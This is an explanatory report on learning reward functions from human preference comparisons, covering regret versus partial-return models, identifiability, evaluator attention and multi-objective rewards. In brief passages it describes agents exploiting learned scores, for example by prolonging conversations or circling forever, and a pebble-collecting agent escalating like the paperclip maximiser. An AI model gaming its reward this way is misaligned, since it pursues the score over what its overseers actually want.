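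*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) used human comparisons, which the researchers made themselves. Its model scores a segment by a weighted sum of rewards, Σ wₜrₜ, and puts this score into the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward rₜ can depend on everything in the segment up to step t. The weight wₜ can depend on the whole segment, so a striking moment can count for more. The usual model is the special case where every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current step.

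They collected between 100 and 1,000 comparisons for each dataset, most of them in under ten minutes. The table gives average scores for agents trained with four kinds of reward, including one with a version of the recurrent memory that Early and colleagues had used.

| Tasks | Built-in reward | Learned, no memory | Learned, recurrent memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
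| Hopping and walking robots | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The Preference Transformer came closest to the built-in reward in all three groups. Recurrent memory was worse than no memory for the robot arm, so memory doesn't always help. In another test, a one-legged robot learned a double backflip from 300 comparisons, but an agent trained on a memoryless reward failed to. The reward for that task has to depend on how many times the robot has turned over.

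These results are weaker evidence about the evaluators than they appear, because the Preference Transformer also did well when a program answered the comparisons using a plain sum of memoryless rewards. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to the past may produce rewards that are easier to learn from, which would help however the evaluator judged. But the memoryless method did worse on some tasks with people's answers than with the program's, so people's answers probably contained something that a plain sum misses.

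Kim and colleagues use the weights to explain the answers but leave them out of the reward that the agent maximises. This is sensible if the weights reflect which moments caught the evaluator's attention. But if the evaluator thinks that some moments matter more, the agent is maximising something other than what the evaluator wants.

Later results are mixed. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that Preference Transformer rewards did worse than memoryless ones in its own experiments, and attributed this partly to sequences being longer than those in training.

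### Keeping a running total

Some judgements depend on the past only through a total, such as that of the cautious evaluator who takes the square root of a flight's total score. If the total so far is G and the next step scores g, the designer can set the reward for that step to √(G + g) − √G. A flight that scores 4 and then 5 earns rewards of 2 and 1, which add up to 3, the square root of 9. Without discounting, maximising the expected sum of these rewards is the same as maximising the expected square root, and only the running total has to be added to the agent's state. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls this kind of addition "stock" and notes that researchers have used it mainly to optimise measures of risk.

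Another option is to keep the state and the rewards but replace the sum. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this with the maximum, the minimum, the mean and several other ways to combine rewards. An evaluator who judges a flight by its worst moment uses the minimum. The minimum reward over a flight is the smaller of the present reward and the minimum of the later rewards, so an algorithm can work backwards from the end, much as it does with a sum. Some other combinations require the algorithm to track more than one number, such as the sum and the number of steps for the mean, or the largest and smallest rewards for the range.

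### What memory cannot mend

A reward function that remembers what happened still can't capture preferences that depend on what might have happened. The pilot with a limit on average roughness found a fast flight on tails acceptable only because the coin might have landed heads. Storing the result of the toss changes nothing, because the pilot already knows it. With any amount of memory, a reward function still gives each complete history a single utility and ranks lotteries by their average utility. Such a ranking always satisfies independence, which the pilot's preferences violate.

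Bowling and colleagues say that adding memory to the state solves their example, in which an evaluator dislikes variance and wants the agent to offset a random 0 or 1 so that the total is always 1. With memory, the agent can do this, and doing so is the best policy if the reward is 2 for a total of 1, 1 for a total of 2, and 0 for a total of 0. But this reward doesn't capture the evaluator's preference, because it ranks a certain total of 1 above a certain total of 2, whereas the evaluator prefers the certain 2. In an environment where the agent could be sure of 2, it would still choose 1.

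A reward function with memory still can't represent cycles, gaps in an ordering, or an absolute priority for safety, because it gives each flight one number. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) train agents directly on pairwise preferences, partly because these can express goals that no single reward function can.

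### Whether unlimited memory makes the claim empty

If a reward can always have more memory, the claim that an evaluator has a latent reward may exclude almost nothing. The reason is the history-dependent reward that Bowling and colleagues define as the change in utility at each step. Let h be the history so far, t the next transition, h·t the history with t added at the end, and u the evaluator's utility. Define the reward as

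r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Adding up these rewards cancels every intermediate utility and leaves the utility of the whole flight. The formula therefore fits any ordering that satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and Bowling and colleagues say that the reward hypothesis then holds trivially.

The formula produces the repaired landing rewards when a single smooth step has utility 1 and a single rough step has utility 0, as before. After a smooth step, it gives 1 for another smooth step and −2 for a rough one. After a rough step, it gives −1 for a smooth step and 0 for another rough one. In a two-step approach, the previous step is the entire history, so a reward function that sees the previous step could have fitted any ranking of the four approaches. The repair therefore gives no evidence that the evaluator penalizes changes.

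The claim is no longer trivial once memory is limited. Suppose the approach has three steps and the state still stores only the previous one. An evaluator who wants the last step to match the first prefers smooth–smooth–smooth to smooth–smooth–rough, but rough–smooth–rough to rough–smooth–smooth. The middle step is smooth in both pairs, so ending smoothly instead of roughly changes the return by the same amount. That amount can't be positive in one pair and negative in the other, so no reward with this much memory fits these preferences. The repaired reward also predicts that the evaluator will be indifferent between rough–rough–rough and smooth–smooth–rough, because it gives both a total of 0.

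Limiting memory also saves data. Consider ten-step approaches in which each step is smooth or rough:

| What the reward can depend on | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|
| The present step | 2 |
| The present step and the one before | 6 |
| The present step and the three before | 30 |
| The whole approach so far | 2,046 |

There are only 1,024 approaches, so a reward with complete memory requires learning more numbers than there are approaches to judge. It also has no basis for scoring an approach the evaluator hasn't judged, whereas a memoryless reward can score that approach immediately because all its steps are familiar.

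A neural network gives similar histories similar rewards instead of storing a separate number for each one, so it can score new flights even if it has access to the whole past. Whether those scores are right depends on which histories the network treats as similar, and this is much harder to inspect than a short list of remembered items. Automata can also become unreadable. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, note that translating a logical description of a task into an automaton typically produces a large one that obscures the original description.

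More comparisons can't compensate for a badly learned memory. Zolnouri and Cayci derive an upper limit on the error in a reward fitted to inferred hidden states. One part of the limit shrinks as the evaluator answers more comparisons, but the part due to mistakes in the model that infers the hidden states does not. This favours adding only the memory that the evaluator's judgements seem to require, as with the single stored step in the landing example.

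### Replies and longer tasks

Developers of language models usually avoid adding rewards over time by scoring a whole reply at once, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes. The reply counts as one transition, so there are no separate rewards to add, and the score can depend on whether the end of the reply contradicts its beginning. But even if such a score fits well, that isn't evidence that a reply's quality is the sum of the quality of each sentence.

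The designer still has to choose what the score can depend on. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also describes rubrics, in which an evaluator, often another language model, scores a reply on criteria such as whether it is correct and respects the user's constraints. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of these scores, so anything the criteria leave out cannot affect it. Zolnouri and Cayci add that a user's beliefs and goals are hidden from the system. The same message can therefore call for different replies, depending on the earlier conversation.

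The assumption about sums can return when a language model carries out a long task with many actions, such as booking a trip. The developer can give the whole record one score, but that score doesn't identify which actions were good. The developer can instead score each action and add up the scores. If every sensible clarifying question earns a point, an agent that asks five earns five points, even if the user would have welcomed one and found the rest tiresome. To correct this, each score must depend on more than the latest exchange, such as the number of earlier questions. If each score may depend on the entire record, the formula of Bowling and colleagues applies again, and for any ordering of the records that satisfies the four axioms, some set of scores will fit.

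## Inferring the reward from comparisons

Suppose the designer has chosen the state well, and some reward over its transitions fits the evaluator's ordering exactly. The algorithm still has to infer that reward from the evaluator's answers. If the algorithm's preference model is wrong, the fitted reward can be wrong too, no matter how carefully the evaluator answers.

### Judging what happened or how well it was done

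Most methods assume that the evaluator compares partial returns. The partial return of a segment A is the sum of the rewards for its transitions, t₁ to tₙ:

G(A) = r(t₁) + r(t₂) + … + r(tₙ)

The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the difference between two partial returns into a probability. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people also care about what will happen after a segment ends, which they can often foresee because segments usually stop partway through a task. In their example, a car moves at high speed near a brick wall. One clip ends just before the car crashes into the wall. In the other, the car starts out likely to crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second.

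They propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best available. Let V(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can get from state s. If chance plays no part, then

regret(A) = V(start of A) − [G(A) + V(end of A)]

Suppose a scrape costs 5 points and a crash costs 100, and nothing can prevent the crash once the clip ends. The car heading for the wall started with a best possible return of 0 and now faces −100, so its regret is 100. The escaping car could not have done better than a scrape, so its regret is 0. The regret model uses the same formula as before, but favours the lower regret:

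P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B)))

With these numbers, it predicts that the evaluator will almost always choose the escape. The partial-return model at temperature 1 predicts that the evaluator will make the opposite choice more than 99% of the time.

When chance plays a part, a good decision can turn out badly. Knox and colleagues therefore define the regret of each step as V(s) − Q(s, a), where V(s) is the expected return from acting as well as possible from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps. Buying a lottery ticket that costs more than it pays on average has positive regret even if the ticket wins, whereas ranking by partial return puts a winning ticket above no ticket.

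The models can also disagree in the landing example. The repaired reward gives 1 for a smooth step and 0 for a rough one, and subtracts 2 for switching between them. A rough first step earns 0 but lowers the best possible total from 2 to 0, so its regret is 2. A smooth step after a rough one earns −1, while a second rough step would have earned 0, so the smooth step's regret is 1. The rough first step therefore has both a higher partial return and a higher regret than the smooth second step.

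The disagreement disappears if both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. A designer who can show complete episodes from the same starting state therefore avoids part of the problem. Christiano and colleagues showed clips of one to two seconds, which leave a lot for the evaluator to anticipate.

Judging by regret is more demanding than judging by partial return, because the evaluator has to recognise the best available decisions, which is difficult in an unfamiliar task, and prefer a good decision to a lucky outcome. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

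### The delivery study

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. The participants compared short clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ended the episode. It lost 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. Some cells also had a coin that added 1 point or a roadblock that subtracted 1. Poor driving was easy to spot on this grid, but the best route was usually hard to work out, so the task did not particularly favour the regret model.

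Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs. The researchers excluded people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, along with any "can't tell" answers. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

They then gave each model the true reward, fitted only its scale, and measured the average penalty on answers held back from the fitting. Algorithms minimise this same penalty when they fit a reward, so lower is better.

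| Model of the answers | Average penalty | Equivalent probability for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret described the answers better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. In another analysis, limited to pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants still tended to choose the segment that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. Partial return therefore leaves out something that influenced the answers, whether or not regret is the right model.

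Next, the researchers pretended not to know the reward and fitted one to the answers under each model. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, and the average return was almost always higher under the regret model. With between 18 and 91 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The partial-return model did this well only because the researchers had collected an extra batch of comparisons to help it. Without that batch, its policies were worse than driving at random.

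This is good evidence about how people answer once they have a reward in mind, but it doesn't show that people start with one, because the researchers had taught the participants this reward. They explained each gain and loss as an amount of money, said that the goal was to make the most money, and let the participants practise driving. An expert pilot judging a flight has no such list of amounts. The researchers had to teach the reward because they couldn't compare two models of how people use it without knowing what it was.

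### What unlimited answers leave open

Even if the evaluator follows the assumed model exactly, their answers may not determine the reward. A reward is identifiable if unlimited answers would narrow it down enough to show which policies are best.

Knox and colleagues prove that answers based on regret always pass this test. A segment has zero regret, the lowest possible, only if every action in it is optimal. With unlimited comparisons of all segments, the algorithm can find the ones that no other segment beats. The actions in those segments are exactly the ones that an optimal policy may take.

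Partial-return answers can fail the test if the evaluator never makes a mistake. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that is equally likely to win or lose, and a loss is worth −10. If a win is worth 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If a win is worth 9, its average is −0.5, so the agent should play safe. An evaluator who compares partial returns gives the same answers in both cases, preferring a win to the safe result and the safe result to a loss. For an evaluator who compares regret, the answers depend on the value of a win. If it is 11, the evaluator prefers the risky action even when it loses, and if it is 9, the evaluator prefers the safe action even to a win.

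The evaluator's mistakes can solve this problem for partial return. Under Bradley–Terry at temperature 10, the evaluator prefers the safe result to a loss of 10 about 73% of the time. It prefers a win to the safe result 75% of the time if the win is worth 11, and 71% if it is worth 9. The algorithm can compare these rates to infer whether a win outweighs a loss. But this works only if the error rate depends on the difference in reward, not, for example, on how easy the difference is to see. At temperature 1, the evaluator would also make so few mistakes that the algorithm would need tens of thousands of answers.

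The same thing can happen in an environment with no randomness if the evaluator compares single steps. Suppose a direct route takes one step with a reward of −3, and a detour takes two steps, each with a reward of −1 in one version of the task and −2 in another. The evaluator prefers a detour step to the direct step in both versions. But the detour's total reward is −2 in the first version and −4 in the second, so it is the better route only in the first. Comparing longer segments would distinguish these two versions, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar example for segments of any fixed length.

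Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect comparisons of equally long segments, but it can change which behavior earns the most reward. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches its goal, so the agent does best by reaching it quickly. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, and the agent now earns more by never reaching the goal. Adding a constant is harmless only if every episode lasts equally long, and Knox and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why researchers often fix the length of episodes.

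A better remedy is to include segments that end early. If one segment reaches the goal after one step and the other is still going after three, their returns are −1 and −3 under the true reward, and 1 and 3 after the shift. The shift reverses which segment has the higher return, so the evaluator's answer distinguishes the two rewards. Most of the extra comparisons in the delivery study were of this kind.

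If segments contain only one transition, partial-return answers also give no information about the discount factor, because there is no later reward to discount. The designer has to choose the discount factor, and that choice can change which policy is best.

In 2022, Joar Skalse and others examined several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons, and worked out which reward functions each kind could not distinguish, even in unlimited amounts. They argued that this ambiguity matters only if it affects what the designer does with the reward. Knox and colleagues point out that Skalse's analysis lets evaluators compare lotteries over trajectories as well as single trajectories. Comparing lotteries directly solves the problem with the risky action, because an evaluator would prefer an even chance of winning or losing to the safe result if a win is worth 11, but not if it is worth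 9.

Whether ambiguity is harmless can also depend on the agent's environment. Knox and colleagues prove that regret answers determine the best policies in the environment where the evaluator gave them, but not necessarily in others. For example, one reward function might give 11 for a win and −10 for a loss, and another 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. At even odds, the risky action is worth 0.5 under both, so every regret is the same and regret answers cannot distinguish the two functions. If the chance of winning falls to 20%, the risky action is worth −5.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. Partial-return answers would distinguish the two functions, because only the first makes a loss worse than the safe result.

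### Mistaking regret for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why algorithms built on partial return have worked so well even if people answer by regret. The partial return and regret models both add up a number for each step and put the difference between the sums into the same formula. The number is the reward in the first model and the optimal advantage, which is the negative of the step's regret, in the second. If people answer by regret, an algorithm designed to learn rewards will therefore learn advantages instead, without any sign that something is wrong.

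In the landing example, this turns out to be harmless. The advantages are:

| Step | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth first step | 1 | 0 |
| Rough first step | 0 | −2 |
| Smooth after smooth | 1 | 0 |
| Rough after smooth | −2 | −3 |
| Rough after rough | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth after rough | −1 | −1 |

The advantages add up to 0 for smooth–smooth, −2 for rough–rough and −3 for each mixed approach. These are the original totals minus 2, so the ranking is the same. But each step's score now measures how it compares with the best choice at that point, not how much the evaluator likes it. A rough step after a rough one gets the same score as a smooth step after a smooth one because each is the best choice at that point, even though the evaluator doesn't like the two equally.

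Knox and colleagues prove that an agent trained on exact advantages has the same best policies as one trained on the true reward. It can also learn faster, because each advantage already includes the effect of later rewards. In tests on 100 small grid tasks, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the fitted advantages than with the true reward. In principle the agent doesn't need this training, because it could take the action with the highest advantage in each state.

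The problem comes from errors in the fitted scores, especially a constant added to every score, which comparisons of equal-length segments can't determine. The best action in each state should have an advantage of 0. Suppose an aircraft can land, with an advantage of 0, or fly another circuit first, with an advantage of −1. If the fitted scores are 2 points too high, landing scores 2 and each circuit scores 1. An agent that takes the higher-scoring action will still land, but one that treats the scores as rewards and maximizes their sum will circle forever, because each circuit adds a point.

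Scores that are too low cause the opposite error. Suppose an aircraft should keep patrolling. Patrolling has an advantage of 0, and crashing has an advantage of −10. If every score is 2 points too low, patrolling scores −2 at every step forever, while crashing scores −12 once. An agent that adds up the scores without discounting will therefore crash.

To test this, Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations on 90 small grid tasks, with a program answering the comparisons by regret. They compared agents that maximised the summed scores with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the best loop back to the same state had a positive or negative total score and whether the task was supposed to end. Including segments that continue past the end of an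 episode, with the agent staying in a final state, brought the highest score in each state closer to 0 but did not remove the error.

So using the wrong model is often less harmful than it sounds, but Knox and colleagues warn against relying on this because, even with the extra segments, they frequently found an arbitrary bias towards ending or prolonging a task.

Their argument also offers another way to interpret the scores used to train language models. Scoring each reply as a whole, without adding up scores over the conversation, amounts to a discount factor of 0. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a reply affects the rest of the conversation, but it is correct if the score is an advantage, because the evaluator has already considered where the reply might lead. For example, a clarifying question may be worth little in itself but score well because it makes a good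 answer possible. The training code is the same either way, but the distinction starts to matter when developers add up scores over several turns, because an agent could then gain by prolonging the conversation.

### Separating wants from mistakes

Partial return and regret are two of many possible rules for how a person answers comparisons. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that behaviour alone can never be enough to infer both the rule and the reward. They describe a person's behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, the process that leads from the reward to what the person does. For any behaviour, many combinations of the two fit perfectly. A pilot who picks the smoother flight every time may want smoothness and choose well, want roughness and always choose the opposite of what they want, or want nothing and be following a habit.

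Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the absurd ones, which are about as simple as any other and can be simpler than a realistic account of what a person wants and where they go wrong. They conclude that some assumption about people has to come from somewhere other than their behaviour.

Some such assumptions are easy to find. Assuming that people are right more often than wrong rules out the possibility that pilots systematically choose the flights they dislike, which nobody believes. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that such assumptions are necessary, since they argue that the data don't supply them. But assuming that people are mostly right doesn't settle harder cases, such as whether giving extra weight to a flight's ending is a mistake.

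A more practical reply is to study people's mistakes in tasks where the reward is known, then apply the findings to tasks where it isn't. The delivery study is a step in this direction, but people may answer differently when the standard is their own and they can't state it. Researchers can also ask evaluators to explain their answers or to reconsider them after a slower replay. Treating a changed answer as correct, though, again assumes something about which judgements count.

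### Limited attention

Xing gives a more specific version of this problem, in which the evaluator sees some differences more clearly than others. In his model, the log-odds of choosing A over B (the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by that of choosing B) are

log-odds = default + attention × (reward of A − reward of B)

Attention is a non-negative number that can vary from pair to pair. The default covers anything else that favours one option, such as its position on the screen. Bradley–Terry at temperature 1 is the case where attention is always 1 and the default is always 0.

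If attention is low but equal for all pairs, the fitted rewards shrink but their ranking doesn't change. If attention varies between pairs, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose landings A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. B and C were recorded from the same angle, which makes them easy to compare, and A was recorded from another. The evaluator prefers A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. The better landing wins more often than not in every pair, yet a Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A, because B's large margin over C raises B's score while A's small margin over C holds A's score down. More answers to the same questions would only make the wrong order look more certain. Ranking the landings by which one wins the majority of answers in each pair would give the right order.

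If evaluators consistently favour clips from a familiar cockpit view, one score per clip can fit their answers perfectly, but the scores will include a bonus for that view. The agent may then learn to seek the view as well as to fly well.

Xing proves that answers alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. If the defaults can take any value, every possible reward fits the answers. Even without defaults, the answers determine only the product of attention and the difference in reward, so a difference of 2 at half attention cannot be distinguished from a difference of 1 at full attention. A larger network or more answers of the same kind won't resolve this. When the differences in reward are small, halving attention also roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to tell which option is better.

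Measurements other than the answers can help. In the experiment with tilted bars, a single answer carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer. That is still very little, but most preference datasets leave out response times. When people looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, the log-odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, about the same increase as for one step of real difference. People may have looked longer because they were already leaning towards that bar, so this doesn't show that looking changed their answers. Xing does not test whether response times work as well for preferences as for judging angles.

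An evaluator's attention and knowledge of the task can also change during a session. Suppose an evaluator compares two clips that have accumulated the same reward so far. The first ends eight steps from the goal and the second apparently ten, so the evaluator prefers the first. Later the evaluator discovers a shortcut that puts the end of the second clip within five steps of the goal, and reverses the answer. The evaluator's reward function has not changed, but an algorithm that assumes constant knowledge will treat the two answers as noise or average them. The regret model has this problem because it assumes that the evaluator knows the best possible continuation. Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy proposed a related model in 2024 that does not assume this. A simpler precaution is to let evaluators practise first and to repeat some early questions at the end.

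### Teaching people to answer in the expected way

Researchers can try to get people to follow an existing model of human preferences instead of looking for a better one. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this, mostly with the same delivery task. As before, they first taught every participant the reward.

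In one experiment, the screen displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to the clips. This requires the true reward, so it can't be used in practice, but it shows how far people will follow such numbers. In another, the researchers trained participants to compare segments by calculating either the "score so far", for partial return, or the "biggest possible final score", for regret. The biggest possible final score ranks segments the same way as regret when they start in the same place and outcomes don't depend on chance. Participants practised on 12 pairs with feedback and learned which ways of choosing to avoid, such as ignoring what the van might earn later. In a variant, they trained on the delivery task and then judged a spaceship task with different rewards.

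The third experiment changed only the question. Control participants were asked "Which path do you prefer?" Some of the others were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage them to judge by partial return, and the rest were asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage them to judge by regret.

The table gives the share of answers that matched the intended rule exactly.

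| What the researchers changed | Intended rule | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained participants | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Trained participants | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained on a different task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Trained on a different task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
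| Reworded the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers worked for both rules, as did training people on the same task they later judged. Rewording the question moved people towards partial return by about ten percentage points and had no clear effect for regret. Regret matched more answers than partial return in every control group, as in the earlier delivery study, so it had less room for improvement. When the training and the judging used different tasks, only the training in partial return carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that having to calculate regret and learn a new task was too tiring. Participants trained in regret reported more difficulty focusing, and they rated their ability to work out regret at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for those trained in partial return.

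The wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the task with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the researchers asked some participants "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a rule that counts both the result of a segment, including luck, and the prospects at its end. The shift towards that rule was not statistically significant, but the answers became significantly more likely under regret.

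The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people in each group, though each person answered about 50 questions. The researchers excluded many participants for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention, including 33 of 60 in the wording experiment. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the group trained in partial return, and only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than their training.

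Answers that fit the preference model more closely don't guarantee a better reward. Training people in partial return on the delivery task made their answers fit the partial-return model much better, but rewards fitted to those answers led to near-optimal driving less often than rewards fitted to the control group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the gaps in what partial-return answers can identify about the reward. In most of the other comparisons, influencing people improved the fitted reward, including the rewording for regret, which had hardly changed how well the answers fitted the regret model.

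### Measuring a preference or making one

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they try to change how the evaluator uses their reward to answer, not the reward itself. This is a reasonable aim, because a clearer question can improve the evaluator's answers without changing what they want. The question is clearer when the evaluator knows whether to judge only what happened in a clip or also where it was heading. For example, someone who thinks a flight went badly can still say truthfully that it was the smoother of two.

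But the experiments can't show that the reward stayed the same, because the participants' reward came from the researchers. The trained participants used amounts they had just learned to calculate, for example, which path had the highest score so far. A pilot with a tacit sense of good handling has no amounts to add up. If a researcher tells the pilot to count only what happens within the clip, the pilot has to decide how much each moment counts, perhaps for the first time. The form of the question may then help to create the preference, as with the student who ranked two bets differently when choosing and when pricing.

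Participants also rated how often they agreed with the rule they had been trained to apply, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). People trained in partial return, the rule that the path with the higher score so far is better, gave it an average of 4.2. People trained in regret gave their rule 6.3. Many of those trained in partial return were evidently applying a rule they didn't fully accept. This isn't a problem for the algorithm as long as it treats their answers as reports of partial return, but it would be a mistake to treat them as the participants' opinions about which path was better overall.

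Evaluators may also change their answers to influence what the system learns. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Lauren Treiman and others in which people adjusted their behaviour when they believed it would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach the system a norm. Such answers can be sincere, but they express what the person wants the system to learn, which may differ from what the person would choose.

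To test whether an intervention measures a preference or creates one, a researcher could ask pilots for their preferences between complete flights, train half of them to judge clips by a given rule, and then ask everyone about the complete flights again. If the trained pilots' preferences shift more than the others', the training has changed the standard it was supposed to measure. The researcher could also collect some answers about immediate outcomes and others about the quality of decisions, and check whether a single reward fits both sets when each has its own preference model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest combining such sets for a different purpose, to use information that each set has and the other lacks. In a lottery, for example, partial-return answers show that winning is better than losing, while regret answers show whether the ticket was worth buying.

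## Several aims, changing wants and several evaluators

Pilots may differ in how they weigh quick reactions against smooth flight, as the jet researchers expected, and one pilot's preference may change from day to day. A single reward function has to reduce these preferences to one trade-off, which depends on details of the method that evaluators never see.

### One person with several aims

Suppose a pilot scores three flights out of ten for speed and smoothness:

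| Flight | Speed | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 |
| Gentle | 1 | 10 |

A pilot who uses fixed weights, say 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for smoothness, scores the fast flight 6.4, the balanced one 5 and the gentle one 4.6, and so picks the fast one. A pilot with a threshold might require a smoothness of at least 4 and then pick the fastest flight that meets it, which is the balanced one. A pilot who gives smoothness strict priority picks the gentle flight and would consider speed only to break a tie.

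No weighted sum ranks the balanced flight first, as with the earlier policy that scored 5 on both aims. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that this happens whenever a good compromise lies in a concave region of the Pareto front (the set of options that can't be improved on one aim without losing on another). Alternating between fast and gentle flights would average 5.5 on both aims, so the weighted sum suits an airline that cares only about averages, but not a passenger who takes just one of the flights.

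Strict priority is easier to imitate with a weighted sum. A weight of 0.9 on smoothness puts these three flights in the right order, and a large enough weight will do the same for any finite list. This fails when outcomes depend on chance, because the expected difference in smoothness can then be so small that some gain in speed will outweigh it, whatever the weight.

However, a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the state includes a running total of smoothness, the designer can reward speed and add 20 points at the end of any flight that reaches the threshold. The balanced flight then earns 25, the gentle one 21 and the fast one 10. The formal limits on tasks with several aims apply to rewards without such a memory, or to preferences that no score for whole flights can represent.

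### Is one reward enough?

The best-known defence of a single number is *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). Its main hypothesis is that the abilities that make up intelligence, such as perception, language and social skill, can all arise from maximising one reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves. Researchers working on the board game Go used to treat openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives. The program AlphaZero received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and learned to balance these considerations better than earlier programs.

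Silver and colleagues also claim that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They add that human feedback can supply a reward for fuzzy goals such as "I'll know it when I see it", which is close to what this report calls tacit understanding. They prefer the general problem of maximising reward to specialised versions with several objectives, because a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases.

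Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, since an agent that can handle any number of rewards can handle one, but the reverse isn't true. They accept that one reward may be enough for some abilities, such as imitation. But when the weights change, an agent that has learned about speed and smoothness separately can adapt almost at once, while an agent that sees only a weighted total has no information to guide it. Separate rewards also make mistakes easier to diagnose, because the agent can report which trade-off it made and what it would have done under another.

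Vamplew and colleagues argue from biology that animals pursue food, water, safety and company without any one primary goal. Brain regions that seem to value these on a common scale value food more when the animal is hungry, so the relative values keep changing. They also worry about AI safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects and ends up inventing technologies and founding a company to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues liken this to the well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips consumes everything else. They expect designers to get the balance between objectives wrong at first, and want people to be able to review and adjust it.

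A single reward can meet some of these objections. An exchange rate that depends on hunger fits into one reward if the state includes hunger. Silver and colleagues also let the environment, which produces the reward, depend on everything that has happened, so their reward can capture the balanced flight too. It still cannot express a strict priority or offer the practical advantages of keeping the aims separate.

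The Go example also doesn't help much with the pilot. AlphaZero could learn how much territory was worth from whether it won. If a pilot values speed and smoothness only as means to winning a dogfight, a reward for winning could likewise determine the exchange rate between them. But if the pilot values both for their own sake, there is no further result to learn the rate from, so it has to come from the pilot's judgements.

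### Aims that discount the future differently

Even a pilot who always gives two aims equal weight can have wants that no reward over transitions combines. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows this with a person who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. The discount factor is 0.5 for play, which is mostly about today, and 0.9 for work, whose benefits come later. The person values a plan by adding up its discounted play and its discounted work:

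| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same values, so playing looks best again. They put off work every day and end up with the worst plan in the table. A reward that depends only on today's choice can't prevent this and still recommend the best plan, because it gives each choice the same value every day.

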